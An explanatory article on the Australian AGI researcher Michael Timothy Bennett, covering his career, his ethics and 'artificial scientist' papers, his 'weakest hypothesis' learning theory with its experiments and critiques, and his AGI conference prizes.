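# Michael Timothy Bennett and his research on artificial general intelligence at the Australian National University

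## Who is Michael Timothy Bennett, and how did he come to study AGI?

Michael Timothy Bennett is an Australian computer scientist who works on the theory of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can adapt to a very wide range of tasks. He earned degrees in music and management and worked in the technology industry for some years before turning to research. He received his doctorate from the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra in 2025. AGI researchers know him mainly for his claim that a learner generalises best when it picks the least restrictive rule that fits its examples. Much of the field assumes it should pick the simplest one. He won prizes at the field's annual conference in 2023 and 2024.

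AGI got its name after most AI researchers had turned to specific problems and a minority wanted a separate word for the original ambition, which the Journal of Artificial General Intelligence describes as general-purpose systems "with intelligence comparable to that of the human mind". The AGI Society owns that journal and has held a conference every year since 2008. The society's *Leadership & Board* page lists Ben Goertzel as chair of the board, Pei Wang as vice chair and journal editor, and Marcus Hutter as a director. The term has since spread far beyond this community, and Bennett (2025), in *What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, complains that hype has made it "something of a Rorschach test". He treats intelligence as adaptation and uses an "artificial scientist" as his benchmark for AGI.

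Much of the theory in this community starts from Ockham's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Making the rule exact requires a measure of simplicity, usually Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. Hutter based AIXI, his model of an ideal agent, on the same idea. AIXI treats every program that could be generating its observations as a hypothesis about its surroundings. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, so ten extra bits cut the weight about a thousandfold. The agent discards the programs that conflict with what it has seen, averages over the rest by weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

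Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, presented the theory behind AIXI as apparently the first complete mathematical theory of rational intelligence. He and Shane Legg also used it to define an agent's intelligence as its expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. No computer can calculate any of this exactly, though working approximations exist, as Bennett notes in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*. Bennett objects to the theory's foundation. He doubts that a hypothesis is good because its description is short, since the length of a description depends on the language that interprets it.

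### From music to software

Michael Timothy Bennett earned a Bachelor of Popular Music from the Queensland Conservatorium in 2008, a Masters in Management from London Business School in 2010, and an advanced master's in computing, specialising in AI, from ANU in 2018, according to his contributor profile in The Conversation (*Michael Timothy Bennett*). In a first-person biography in the Madras Courier (*Elija Perrier & Michael Timothy Bennett*), he writes that he began his career as a musician and calls his path to research "circuitous". He adds that he might never have gone to university if conservatories did not admit people for their musical ability.

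The dates leave roughly seven years for work in industry. Both profiles list game development across four continents, on franchises including The Sims, Sniper Elite and Total War. The Org's *Michael Timothy Bennett*, an entry on a site that collects staff profiles, adds that he worked on CastleVille at the games company Zynga and was chief product officer at Angelo Investments. It also lists him as a sessional academic at ANU from 2017. These details are plausible, but no source from the employers confirms them.

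Bennett describes himself as co-founder and chief operating officer (COO) of Eigen Technologies, a London firm that uses machine learning to extract information from documents. But the company's *About us* page names two founders, Lewis Z. Liu and Jonathan Feuer, and Artificial Lawyer's *Legal AI's Dark Horse, Eigen Technologies, Comes Into The Light* (2017) names the same two. In a press release, Eigen Technologies (2023) announced David Brooks as its "first" COO.

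Some of the confusion may come from the firm's early months. Eigen dates its founding to August 2015, while Artificial Lawyer puts it in 2014. *Company Overview for EIGEN TECHNOLOGIES LTD*, from the British register Companies House, shows that the company began in October 2014 as M-Squared Tech Limited and changed its name the following August, which explains the difference. A person could have held a senior role in such a start-up and later dropped out of the official history. Still, the titles of co-founder and COO rest on Bennett's own account, and the company's published account does not support them.

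### The doctorate at ANU

According to his thesis, Bennett began his research at ANU in March 2019. In *How to Build Conscious Machines*, Bennett (2025) describes his master's and doctoral work there as a single project that started with fractal compression and ended with consciousness. Fractal compression stores an image as a set of transformations that regenerate it when a computer applies them repeatedly. This was a fitting start because researchers in the AIXI tradition equate intelligence with compression, and Bennett's best-known result is an argument against that view.

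Thirteen people advised Bennett. Those outside his final panel were Hutter, whose theory he came to dispute; Michael Barnsley, the mathematician who developed fractal compression; Sylvie Thiébaux; Marcus Hegland; Elizabeth Williams; Ehsan Nabavi; Uwe Zimmer; and Badri Vellambi. Bennett attributes this large number of advisors to the pandemic, a restructuring at the university and his own refusal to take most of the advice he got.

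Yoshihiro Maruyama, of ANU's School of Computing, became Bennett's primary supervisor two years into the doctorate. By the time Bennett wrote his acknowledgements, the university listed a panel of five: Maruyama, Sean Welsh, Anna Ciaunica, Colin Klein and Samuel Allen Alexander. Bennett particularly credits Welsh and Ciaunica with helping him finish. Welsh, an independent researcher, supervised him unpaid in his spare time. Welsh and Ciaunica also co-wrote a 2024 preprint with Bennett on why anything is conscious.

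Bennett writes that most of the money came from his own savings. The rest came from an Australian Government Research Training Program scholarship and grants from the Portuguese science foundation FCT and the Japan Science and Technology Agency. The Japanese grant also paid for his first journal article with Maruyama. In the thesis, Bennett tells Maruyama that without that article "my academic career might have been over before it began".

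### Learning ethics from examples

*Philosophical Specification of Empathetic Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Bennett and Maruyama, 2021) sets out what a machine would need to learn ethics rather than merely imitate it. It appeared as a preprint in July 2021 and in *IEEE Transactions on Cognitive and Developmental Systems* in June 2022. ANU's record for the journal article (Bennett and Maruyama, 2022) shows 19 citations in Scopus.

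Bennett and Maruyama start with the problem of trust. Companies that cannot vouch for a learning algorithm have a human supervise it. Uber, for example, had a safety driver in the self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Bennett and Maruyama suspect that such employees are there as much to take on liability as to prevent accidents. They would prefer a machine whose intent people can inspect.

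Bennett and Maruyama define the intent of an ethical code using a set S of situations and a set R of responses. The code can be written as a list D of every pair (s, r) in which response r is ethical in situation s, or as a sentence c that is true of exactly those pairs. They call c the code's intent. A machine that has only the list is a mimic, because it can't determine why a pair is on the list or how to respond in a situation the list omits. With c, a machine can judge situations it has never met and give its reasons.

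Nobody can write out D, and hand-written rules fail as they do in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. So the machine must infer c from a limited set of examples. Many sentences will fit them, and Bennett and Maruyama tell the machine to choose the weakest, the one that asserts as little as possible while still being necessary and sufficient to account for the examples. Suppose the examples all show someone in a shop returning a customer's dropped wallet. "Return dropped wallets to customers in shops" fits, and so does "return what people drop". The broader sentence covers more situations, so it is more likely to fit a new one.

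Bennett's later theory of learning grew out of this idea. In 2021 he and Maruyama described the preference for weak sentences as consistent with Ockham's razor, but by 2023 he was proposing it as a replacement for the razor.

The rule, as the article states it, also has a flaw. The sentence "return what people drop in shops, and elsewhere do anything you like" agrees with every example too, and it permits more than either of the others. Taken literally, it is the weakest of the three, but it is useless as ethics. The only way to exclude such sentences is to use a language in which the machine cannot write them, and Bennett and Maruyama say little about what that language must leave out. In his later work, Bennett sets the vocabulary first.

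They also claim that the weakest sentence will reflect causes rather than mere correlations, so bias arising from correlations would disappear, provided the causal relationships are observable. The claim depends heavily on that condition, because if two features always occur together in the examples, a preference for weakness cannot reveal which of them matters. The article contains no algorithm and no experiment that might show how often this happens. They say they want to define success before anyone tries to engineer it.

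### The Mirror Symbol Hypothesis

Bennett and Maruyama thought that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, did not understand what words mean, and a sentence about ethics is no use to a machine like that. They compared GPT-3 to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who manipulates Chinese characters by rule without understanding them. Part of their evidence was that GPT-3 failed at arithmetic with larger numbers, but later models have overcome that failure, so it no longer supports the argument. Their more basic objection was that GPT-3 had learned only how words relate to other words.

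To solve this, they propose building meaning from the states of a body's sensors and actuators. They borrow the structure of a symbol from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who gave it three parts: a sign, such as the spoken word "horse"; a referent, the horse; and an interpretant, the effect of the sign on whoever perceives it. In their machine, the interpretant is again a sentence c, learned from examples using the same preference for weakness, and it links the sound of the word to stored experience of horses.

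The Mirror Symbol Hypothesis follows from this design. Mirror neurons fire both when an individual performs an act and when it watches another perform it. In the proposed machine, the same c is true when the machine uses a symbol and when it observes someone else doing what the symbol stands for. Watching a person suffer would therefore call up the machine's own record of suffering. If its goals resemble the person's, it can infer that the person wants the suffering to stop. Bennett and Maruyama suggest that this could amount to empathy, which they define as inferring what another individual experiences and wants, and feeling something of that want.

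To meet that condition, the machine would need drives close to human pain, pleasure and hunger, as well as comparable experiences. The authors concede that such drives look very difficult to build. The machine would also have to tell itself apart from the person it watches, or the result would be emotional contagion rather than empathy. The authors don't claim that the machine would be conscious.

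The machine would learn what most people around it consider right at a given time, not what is right. Bennett and Maruyama note that a machine raised by a criminal organisation would learn that organisation's morality. They offer a way to learn an existing morality, which is much less than the paper's title might suggest. They leave open where moral norms come from and how anyone could get from facts about human opinion to an "ought".

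### The Artificial Scientist

The other joint paper appeared in the AGI Society's proceedings. In *The Artificial Scientist*, Bennett and Maruyama (2022) asked what it would take to build a machine that does science, and compared three traditions that might produce one. Logicists build intelligence from explicit symbols and rules of inference. Emergentists expect it to arise from many simple parts interacting, as in a neural network. Universalists start with a mathematical definition of ideal intelligence and derive the agent from it, as Hutter did with AIXI.

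Each has a well-known weakness. In the ethics article, Bennett and Maruyama had already argued against pure symbol systems, which don't convincingly explain how symbols get their meaning. They saw neural networks such as GPT-3 as mimics. No computer can run AIXI. In *The Artificial Scientist*, they concluded that only a unified or hybrid approach would suffice, and examined two theories that partly meet that requirement.

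In the AGI chapter of his thesis, an updated version of this survey, Bennett changes the categories to search and approximation but still concludes that hybrids are best. His examples include Goertzel's Hyperon and NARS, a reasoning system that Wang originated, so his preferences are compatible with those of the people who run the AGI Society. He also still uses the artificial scientist as his working test for AGI.

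### Since the doctorate

Bennett completed the thesis on 13 May 2025 and put it online later that month. On 20 September he announced on the social network Bluesky that the examiners had recommended accepting it with no corrections. Three days later he wrote that he had become an editor of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, without saying which kind; Wang remains editor-in-chief. By 15 November he had the degree. He had remarked on the coincidence that the thesis had 13 chapters, drew on 13 papers and involved 13 advisers, and he hinted to his followers that the university had issued the degree on the 13th.

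His position since then is harder to establish. *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness* (Bennett, 2026), a preprint from February 2026, lists ANU as his affiliation. So does *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2026), which he wrote with Elija Perrier, a quantum-computing researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, for a symposium on machine consciousness the next month. Neither paper lists his job title, and both give a personal email address, where his 2025 survey of AGI gave a university one.

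An affiliation line like this could mean a salaried job, an honorary appointment, or that he did the work while he was a student. MINT Lab, which studies the ethics and philosophy of AI, lists him as a research affiliate on an undated page, *Michael Timothy Bennett*, but the wording suggests that the page dates from early in his doctorate. The Org lists him as a "scientist" at Bennett's Razor since December 2023. As of December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether ANU employs him, and under what title, or whether he has moved elsewhere.

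## What is the central idea of his work on learning?

Bennett's central claim is that a learner should choose, from the hypotheses that fit its examples, the one that rules out the least. In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, Bennett (2023) stated this rule as "Explanations should be no more specific than necessary" and named it Bennett's Razor. It concerns what a hypothesis permits, whereas Ockham's razor concerns its form, usually its length. For example, "All things are blue crabs" is very short but excludes almost everything, while a long and complicated sentence can assert nothing.

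He defines the weakness of a hypothesis as how much it permits. W-maxing means choosing the weakest hypothesis that fits, and simp-maxing means choosing the one with the simplest form. In *Why the Third Axis Is Freedom*, Bennett (2026) renamed weakness "freedom" because "people hated the name weakness", but kept the same definition.

### States, statements and policies

The definitions belong to Stack Theory, Bennett's account of the world as layers of abstraction in which each layer interprets the one above it. They start with a set Φ of states, each a complete snapshot of the world. A program, in Bennett's unusual sense, is any set of states and doesn't have to run. It is true in the states it contains. For example, the program "the door is unlocked" is the set of all states in which the door is unlocked.

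A body or a machine can make only a limited number of distinctions. Bennett represents these as a vocabulary v, a finite set of programs. A statement is a set of programs from v that can all be true at once, and L_v is the set of all statements.

*Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) gives a small example with two programs, each a set of states: a = {1, 2, 4} and b = {1, 3, 4}. Program a could mean "the door is unlocked" and b "the light is on". Both are true in states 1 and 4, which differ only in something this vocabulary cannot express. The vocabulary allows four statements: {a}, {b}, {a, b} and the empty statement, which asserts nothing.

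The extension of a statement l, written Ext(l), is the set of all statements that contain l, including l itself. The weakness of l is the number of statements in its extension. Here {a} has weakness 2, because only {a} and {a, b} contain it. The statement {a, b} has weakness 1, and the empty statement has weakness 4.

A statement also generates the next layer of the stack. Each statement in its extension becomes a single program, namely the set of states in which that statement is true. These programs form the new layer's vocabulary. Starting from {a}, the new vocabulary contains {1, 2, 4} and {1, 4}. The second is a single program meaning "unlocked and lit", which took two programs to express in the old layer. In his thesis, Bennett compares this to the way the programming language Python sits on top of C.

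A task is a pair of sets, inputs I and correct outputs O. An input is a partial description of a situation, and an output is a statement that completes it. For white in chess, the inputs could be all unfinished games that white can still win, and the correct outputs all continuations in which white wins. A policy π is a statement that constrains which outputs the system may choose. It is correct when Ext(I) ∩ Ext(π) = O, meaning it permits all the correct completions of the inputs and none of the wrong ones.

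Learning means going from a child task to a parent task. A child has some of the parent's inputs, and all its correct outputs are also correct for the parent. For example, the games someone has played so far are a child of chess as a whole. Usually several policies are correct for the child, but they differ in what they permit for other inputs. The learner has to pick one without seeing the parent.

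### Why a weaker policy should generalise

Let U be the set of unseen statements, those that complete none of the child's inputs. Assume that the learner has no idea which of them the parent task will require, so every subset of U is equally likely. Under that assumption, *Why Is Anything Conscious?* by Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica (2024) gives the chance that a policy generalises as

2^|Ext(π)∩U| / 2^|U|

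A set of n statements has 2^n subsets, so the parent could require any of 2^|U| different sets. The policy still works if it permits every statement in the required set, which happens only when that set is a subset of Ext(π)∩U. There are 2^|Ext(π)∩U| such subsets.

Suppose there are four unseen statements, which gives 16 possible sets of requirements. A policy that permits three of the four statements meets the requirements in 8 of the 16 cases, and a policy that permits only one meets them in 2. Each further statement a policy prohibits halves its chance of meeting the requirements. AIXI's starting weights follow a similar pattern, but they halve with each extra bit of program length.

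Bennett's first proof assumed that all tasks were equally likely but miscounted them, as the AI researcher Nora Belrose pointed out. In the thesis he calls this "a significant error" and adds several steps that treat tasks with the same correct outputs as one. The formula stayed the same. The corrected proof still starts from equally likely tasks and reaches the count of subsets through those extra steps, so the result depends mostly on that assumption.

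The result also depends on what counts as success. Under the formula, a policy succeeds if it permits everything the parent requires, even if it also permits wrong outputs, so a policy that permits all four unseen statements scores 16/16. If a policy had to permit exactly the required statements, only one of the 16 sets would match any given policy, so every policy would score 1/16 and weakness would make no difference. Bennett's definition of a correct policy is stricter than his count, because it also excludes wrong completions of the task's inputs. In 2026, he acknowledged that his newer version of the theorem does not penalise extra outputs, and that a different assumption about future demands can reverse the ranking.

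Because the vocabulary is finite, a computer can in principle calculate all of this exactly, which is impossible for AIXI. Bennett's 2022 manuscript "Computable Artificial General Intelligence" is about this. It had been under review at an IEEE journal for three years when he finished his thesis, and he published its key result at the AGI conferences instead. The calculation can still require a lot of computation, since a vocabulary of n programs can produce up to 2^n statements.

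To show that the shortest correct policy need not be the weakest, Bennett gives a task with two correct policies, {z} and {j, k}. Simp-maxing picks {z} because it has only one program. W-maxing picks {j, k} because it appears in four of the example's six statements, while z appears in two. But the example counts only the longest statements, and by Bennett's definition every subset of them is also a statement. When those are included, {z} has a weakness of 112 and {j, k} has 77, so {z} is the weaker policy, and the two are no longer both correct for the same task. Other examples that follow the definition do separate the two rules, so the proposition holds, but the published example does not prove it.

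### The arithmetic experiments

Bennett compared the two rules on binary addition and multiplication. Each problem was a string of eight bits, four for the input and four for the answer, which gives 16 correct strings per operation. His program deleted the same bit from all 16, and the learner had to restore it. The learner saw a random sample of 4 to 14 complete strings. The program then computed the weakest and the shortest formulas that fitted the sample, both in propositional logic (formulas built from "and", "or" and "not"). A trial counted as a success only if the formula reproduced all 16 strings and nothing else. Bennett ran between 75 and 256 trials for each sample size.

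| Operation | Examples seen | Success, weakest | Success, shortest | Ratio | Average share recovered, weakest | Average share recovered, shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% ± 3.9 | 10% ± 3.7 | 1.1 | 75% | 48% |
| Addition | 10 | 27% ± 6.4 | 13% ± 4.8 | 2.1 | 91% | 69% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% ± 10.6 | 24% ± 9.7 | 2.8 | 98% | 91% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% ± 2.6 | 1% ± 1.1 | 5.0 | 74% | 58% |
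| Multiplication | 10 | 16% ± 4.5 | 8% ± 3.4 | 2.0 | 86% | 78% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% ± 6.1 | 21% ± 5.0 | 2.2 | 96% | 93% |

The margins are 95% confidence intervals, in percentage points. W-maxing succeeded at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of simp-maxing, an improvement of 10% to 400%. Bennett's thesis abstract correctly gives this as "110–500% the rate". *Is Complexity an Illusion?* and *Why the Third Axis Is Freedom* incorrectly report it as an improvement of 110–500%, which would mean 2.1 to 6 times the rate.

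Both ends of the range are uncertain. The 1.1 is well within the margin of error. The 5 comes from at most 256 trials, so it is based on about 13 successes against two or three. The results with 14 examples are much more reliable. In those, the weakest formula succeeded a little more than twice as often in multiplication and nearly three times as often in addition.

This is decent evidence that w-maxing can beat simp-maxing, but it doesn't test the proposition directly. Addition is a highly regular task, not a random draw from all possible tasks. The experiment also penalized extra outputs, which the formula doesn't include. The fit between arithmetic and this logical vocabulary probably helped the weakest formula, but an experiment with only two operations and one vocabulary can't show how much. Bennett also didn't compare his rule with an AIXI-style learner, which averages over many hypotheses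 rather than relying only on the shortest.

### Why simple rules work so often

Bennett writes in the thesis that he had expected w-maxing to amount to simp-maxing, and that the results astounded him. They left him wondering why simpler hypotheses so often do better if simplicity isn't what makes them generalise.

In *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, Bennett first argues that a statement's simplicity depends on the layer that interprets it. Suppose a vocabulary contains every possible program. The set of states in which a statement is true is then itself a program, so a single program can replace any statement, however long. Every constraint therefore has a form of length one, and length gives no basis for choosing a policy.

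The second part explains why simplicity is correlated with generalisation. A bounded region of space can hold only finite information, so real vocabularies are finite, and some constraints get short forms while others need long ones. Bennett argues that selection decides which constraints get the short forms. Natural selection favours organisms that adapt, and engineers design programming languages to be versatile. In both cases there is also pressure to keep vocabularies small, because a larger one makes the search for a policy much harder. Vocabularies satisfy both pressures by giving weak constraints short forms. Simplicity is then correlated with generalisation without causing it, much as riding in an ambulance is correlated with dying because serious injury leads to both.

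This explanation is attractive and would account for the success of Ockham's razor without assuming that the universe is simple. But Bennett proves only that a vocabulary of this kind can exist. He argues that evolution and engineering tend to produce one, but offers no measurements from organisms or programming languages.

There is also a problem in the proof of the first part. Bennett treats a long statement and its one-program replacement as having the same extension because they are true in the same states. But if the program c = {1, 4}, "unlocked and lit", is added to the example of the door and the light, {c} and {a, b} are true in the same states, yet {c} has weakness 4 and {a, b} has weakness 2. In his 2026 paper, Bennett proves that statements with equal extensions must be identical. The point about length still holds, since a single program can express any constraint. But weakness,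 as he defines it, also changes with the form of a statement, although he presents it as purely a matter of function. Counting states instead of statements would avoid this, but his generalisation formula counts statements.

### How much rests on the assumptions

The theory depends mainly on the uniform assumption and the vocabulary. Bennett defends the first in his thesis by saying that the environment doesn't favour any task, so any other distribution would be an unnecessary assumption. But uniformity is itself a strong assumption, because if every set of unseen requirements is equally likely, past examples carry no information about future ones. Someone who has seen that 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 1 = 3 has learned nothing about 2 + 2. The learner can only avoid ruling things out, which is why the weakest policy does best under this assumption.

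*The Wrong Razor* (2026), a conference paper in support of Bennett's Razor, replaces uniformity with exchangeability, the assumption that swapping one unseen requirement for another leaves the probabilities unchanged. This covers more cases but still treats every unseen requirement as equally likely, whereas most learning succeeds because some are more likely than others.

The vocabulary matters at least as much. It determines which policies the learner can express and how many completions each one has. It also has to exclude useless permissive rules like the one in the dropped-wallet example. Bennett accepts that w-maxing won't make up for a poor vocabulary. In his thesis, the upper bound on intelligence involves choosing the vocabulary as well as the policy. The best vocabulary is the one in which the weakest correct policy permits the most beyond the task. He argues in defence that a vocabulary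 is a fact about a physical body, whereas the language in which AIXI measures length is a free choice. That may be true of an animal, but an engineer still has to choose the vocabulary for software.

### What defenders of simplicity answer

Many people outside Bennett's circle share his complaint that simplicity depends on language, though this does not mean they endorse weakness. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) criticises appeals to Ockham's razor for leaving "simplicity" undefined. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), an overview of the prediction theory behind AIXI, describes the choice of reference machine, the computer that defines program length, as a widely recognised challenge. It also questions how much Ockham's razor adds to the theory, whose distinctive merit is that it predicts reliably across a universal range of cases.

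The usual defence is that changing the reference machine alters program lengths by at most a constant, so the choice matters less as data accumulate, and that some machines are more natural than others. The April 2026 version of *The Wrong Razor* replies that the ranking of agents still depends on the machine. Hutter himself, with Jan Leike, showed in 2015 that AIXI's optimality depends on the choice of machine. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) claims only that no other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's own prior, the weights it gives to hypotheses before seeing any data. W-maxing is also optimal under its own assumption about tasks, so the disagreement is over which assumption describes the world better.

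Lattimore and Hutter (2011) take the opposite side on that question in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. "No free lunch" theorems show that no learner beats any other on average when all problems are equally likely. Lattimore and Hutter instead favour a bias towards problems with compressible structure. They describe a classifier whose error is at most roughly proportional to the complexity of the function it must learn, so it does well when that function is simple.

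*The Wrong Razor* also shows that, on a finite set of hypotheses, any prior that gives each one some weight is within a factor of two of a simplicity prior for some code, namely one that assigns shorter code words to likelier hypotheses. The paper uses this result to show that "prefer the simple" has no definite meaning until someone fixes the code. But the result also applies to a preference for weak hypotheses, which is therefore very nearly a preference for simplicity under a suitable code. This fits Bennett's remark in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* that w-maxing and simp-maxing are not mutually exclusive.

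Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, offers a different defence that does not use description length. It measures the simplicity of a whole class of hypotheses by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. A lower VC dimension gives a stronger guarantee that performance on the examples will carry over to new cases. The guarantee doesn't require the world to be simple, though it holds only relative to the chosen class. A 2026 continuation on regularization extends the argument to richer collections of classes, where the learner must trade fit against simplicity. Bennett's objection that simplicity is a matter of form does not apply to this defence, because VC dimension depends on how the hypotheses label cases, not on how they are written.

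### Neural networks and outside checks

A task with 16 cases provides little evidence about large neural networks. In 2023 Bennett conjectured that language models may fabricate things because their training minimises error rather than maximising weakness. He also wondered whether optimising for weakness could induce grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples.

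*Why the Third Axis Is Freedom*, from August 2026, contains his first substantial attempt at a test. It builds on Explorative Modeling, a training method from Gladstone and colleagues in which a model generates K outputs for each example and learns only from the closest. Across 144 training runs, Bennett found that a larger K raised the measured freedom of the models or left it at its maximum. He then compared choosing trained models by validation score with choosing them by freedom, and the models chosen by freedom did better in 29 of 30 cases. This is better evidence than the arithmetic, but choosing by freedom could make use of unlabelled inputs from the wider task, which may explain some of its advantage.

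Applying the idea to a large language model would require a probability cut-off. Bennett counts an output as permitted if the model gives it any positive probability, and language models normally give every possible next word some probability, so without a cut-off they would all be equally free. He also shows that freedom alone does not determine performance. In one of his examples, there are three valid outputs and the model gets two attempts to match a target. A model that splits its probability evenly between two of the outputs succeeds half the time. A model that permits all three but puts 99.8% of its probability on one succeeds only a third of the time, despite having more freedom.

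Bennett calls his theory "a fairly obscure theory", and it has received little independent scrutiny. Besides Belrose's correction, there is a 2024 comment by Gabriel Simmons on whether the framework can handle sorting things into several classes. Bennett replied that it can if one adds a program that marks the class, which Simmons had also pointed out. Bennett has restated the result himself, including in *Optimal Policy Is Weakest Policy* (2025), a paper for AGI-25. As of December 2026 there is no known independent replication of the arithmetic experiments, although the code is public and the tasks are small. Gladstone and colleagues report gains from their method on image, video and language models, but they did not measure freedom, so their work supports Bennett's theory only if one accepts his interpretation of it.

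## What did he present at the AGI conferences, and which prizes did he win?

Bennett published most of his theory at the AGI conferences. The proceedings of the meetings from 2021 to 2025 contain eleven of his papers, nine of which he wrote alone. He won the prize for best student paper in 2023 and again in 2024.

His first three papers are from the October 2021 AGI meeting in Palo Alto, as shown by *14th AGI 2021*, a page on dblp, an online bibliography of computer science. They are dated 2022 because the proceedings came out that year, so they could be mistaken for papers from the AGI Society's August 2022 meeting in Seattle (AGI-22), where Bennett apparently had no paper. dblp lists nine conference papers by him up to the end of 2024. Eight are from AGI-21, AGI-23 and AGI-24, and the ninth is from a 2021 IEEE conference.

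| Meeting | Bennett's papers | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| AGI-21, Palo Alto | *Symbol Emergence and the Solutions to Any Task*; *Compression, The Fermi Paradox and Artificial Super-Intelligence*; *The Artificial Scientist* (with Maruyama) | None |
| AGI-22, Seattle | None found | None |
| AGI-23, Stockholm | *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*; *On the Computation of Meaning*; *Emergent Causality* | Best Student Paper, for *Emergent Causality* |
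| AGI-24, Seattle | *Is Complexity an Illusion?*; *Computational Dualism* | Best Student Paper ($250), for *Computational Dualism* |
| AGI-25, Reykjavik | *What Is Artificial General Intelligence?*; *Optimal Policy Is Weakest Policy*; *Quantum AGI* (with Perrier) | None |
| AGI-26, San Francisco | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

In the two papers he wrote alone for AGI-21, Bennett argued that people could communicate meaningfully with an AI, or with any other organism, only if it had feelings and experiences like theirs. He connected this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why there is no sign of other civilisations. He later called that explanation "too vague to be of significance for engineering" in *On the Computation of Meaning, Language Models and Incomprehensible Horrors* (Bennett, 2023), partly because it relied on weakness without defining it well, but he had the definitions by AGI-23.

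He had a larger role at AGI-25. dblp's *18th AGI 2025* lists him as one of three editors of the proceedings, and the AGI Conference website lists him as one of twelve keynote speakers. The speakers range from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, to two doctoral students, and include Bennett's supervisor Anna Ciaunica.

There is no sign that Bennett had a similar role at AGI-26, held on 27–30 July 2026. The AGI Society's *Events* page lists seven speakers "and more", and he is not one of the seven. The bookseller Late Knight Books lists four editors for the proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), and he is not among them. Neither source lists the papers, so it is unconfirmed whether he contributed one or attended.

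### Two student prizes

The Conversation's profile of Bennett lists "a best paper award" in 2023 but omits the word "student", which matters because the conference gives separate prizes for the best papers overall. In 2024, according to the AGI Conference website, the $1,250 Kurzweil Prize went to Arash Sheikhlar and Kristinn Thórisson, and two more best-paper prizes of $1,000 each went to other teams. Bennett received the OpenCog Foundation's $250 student prize. AGI Society's *AGI-24 Conference Award Winners* lists the same winners. The meeting accepted 25 of 55 submissions, so the field was small.

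Sources also differ on how many prizes he won. MINT Lab, an ANU group, reports in *Michael Bennett Wins AGI Best Student Paper (Again)* that he won the student prize in 2023 "for the second year running". That would put his first prize at AGI-22, where he seems to have had no paper. On his Bluesky profile, written while he was finishing his doctorate, Bennett says he won two awards, and in his thesis he thanks the 2023 and 2024 conferences for them. Two is almost certainly right. MINT Lab may have written its page after the 2024 prize and named the wrong year and paper, but that is a guess.

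He won no prizes in 2025. The AGI Society's *Four Days Of Exploration Into The Latest AGI Research and Innovation* lists that year's winners under an old "AGI-24" heading, but their papers are in the AGI-25 proceedings. His co-author Elija Perrier was one of the winners.

### Learning the difference between seeing and doing

The 2023 prize paper, *Emergent Causality and the Foundation of Consciousness* (Bennett, 2023), is about the difference between seeing something happen and making it happen. Bennett's example is a man named Larry, who wears a raincoat only when it rains. Anyone who sees Larry in his raincoat can conclude that it is raining, but forcing him to put it on won't make it rain.

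The computer scientist Judea Pearl expresses this difference with the do operator. Let C mean that Larry is wearing the coat and R that it is raining, and suppose it rains on 30% of days. Then

p(R | C) = 1, but p(R | do[C]) = p(R) = 0.3

Pearl draws causes as arrows between variables, here from rain to coat. The operator do[C] sets the coat variable C from outside the system and deletes the arrows leading into it, so the weather can no longer be inferred from the coat.

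An agent that cannot make this distinction will misjudge the effects of its own actions. Neither AIXI nor Bennett's own learner has a do operator, yet both are supposed to learn as accurately as possible. Bennett wanted to explain how they could do so without one.

He begins by replacing the operator with an ordinary variable A, meaning "we forced Larry into the coat". When A is true, Larry wears the coat whatever the weather. When A is false, whether he wears it depends on rain, as before. Ordinary conditional probabilities then give the right answers, p(R | C, A) = 0.3 and p(R | C, not A) = 1. The statistician Philip Dawid had published this idea in 2002. Bennett cited Dawid in a corrected version of his paper and explained that he had not known of the earlier work.

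Someone must still define A in advance. Bennett shows how a learner could do without this. His theory has no ready-made variables, only statements, which are sets of programs from the learner's vocabulary. Let c be the statement "Larry put on a raincoat" and a the statement "Larry put on a raincoat because we forced him to". Everything in c is also in a, so c ⊆ a. The remainder, a − c, marks the event as an intervention. If the vocabulary is too poor to express that difference, the remainder is empty and the learner cannot tell the two statements apart. When the vocabulary is rich enough and a task requires the distinction, only policies that make it are correct for that task. Bennett concludes that w-maxing will lead the learner to make the distinction without a built-in operator.

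Bennett also bases his account of the self on the remainder. Suppose a robot puts the coat on Larry and later opens a door, and both times the remainder includes signals from the robot's arm. The shared signals identify who was behind both actions, which gives the robot a rudimentary "me". If someone else, whom Bennett calls Harvey, forced Larry into the coat, the remainder would identify Harvey. The robot could then look for the weakest goal that explains Harvey's choices, filling the gaps with goals of its own, as in the Mirror Symbol Hypothesis. If Harvey is doing the same, it helps the robot to model Harvey's model of the robot, and so on as far as its memory allows.

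Bennett calls this awareness "in a narrow sense", meaning that the system has information about itself and others and acts on it. He leaves aside the "hard problem" of why experience should accompany any of this. He expects such a learner to attribute intentions to tools, the sea or anything else that affects its goals, much as people do. A learner with a poor vocabulary might build several unconnected selves.

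The paper gives a plausible account of how a learner could represent interventions, but it is weaker on how the learner would discover their effects. A robot that has only watched Larry has no evidence about what happens when it forces him into the coat, so it has to intervene to find out. With Pearl's method, a scientist who has a correct diagram of the causes can often calculate an intervention's effect from observations alone. Bennett's learner distinguishes seeing from doing, as Pearl's method does, but it can't make this calculation.

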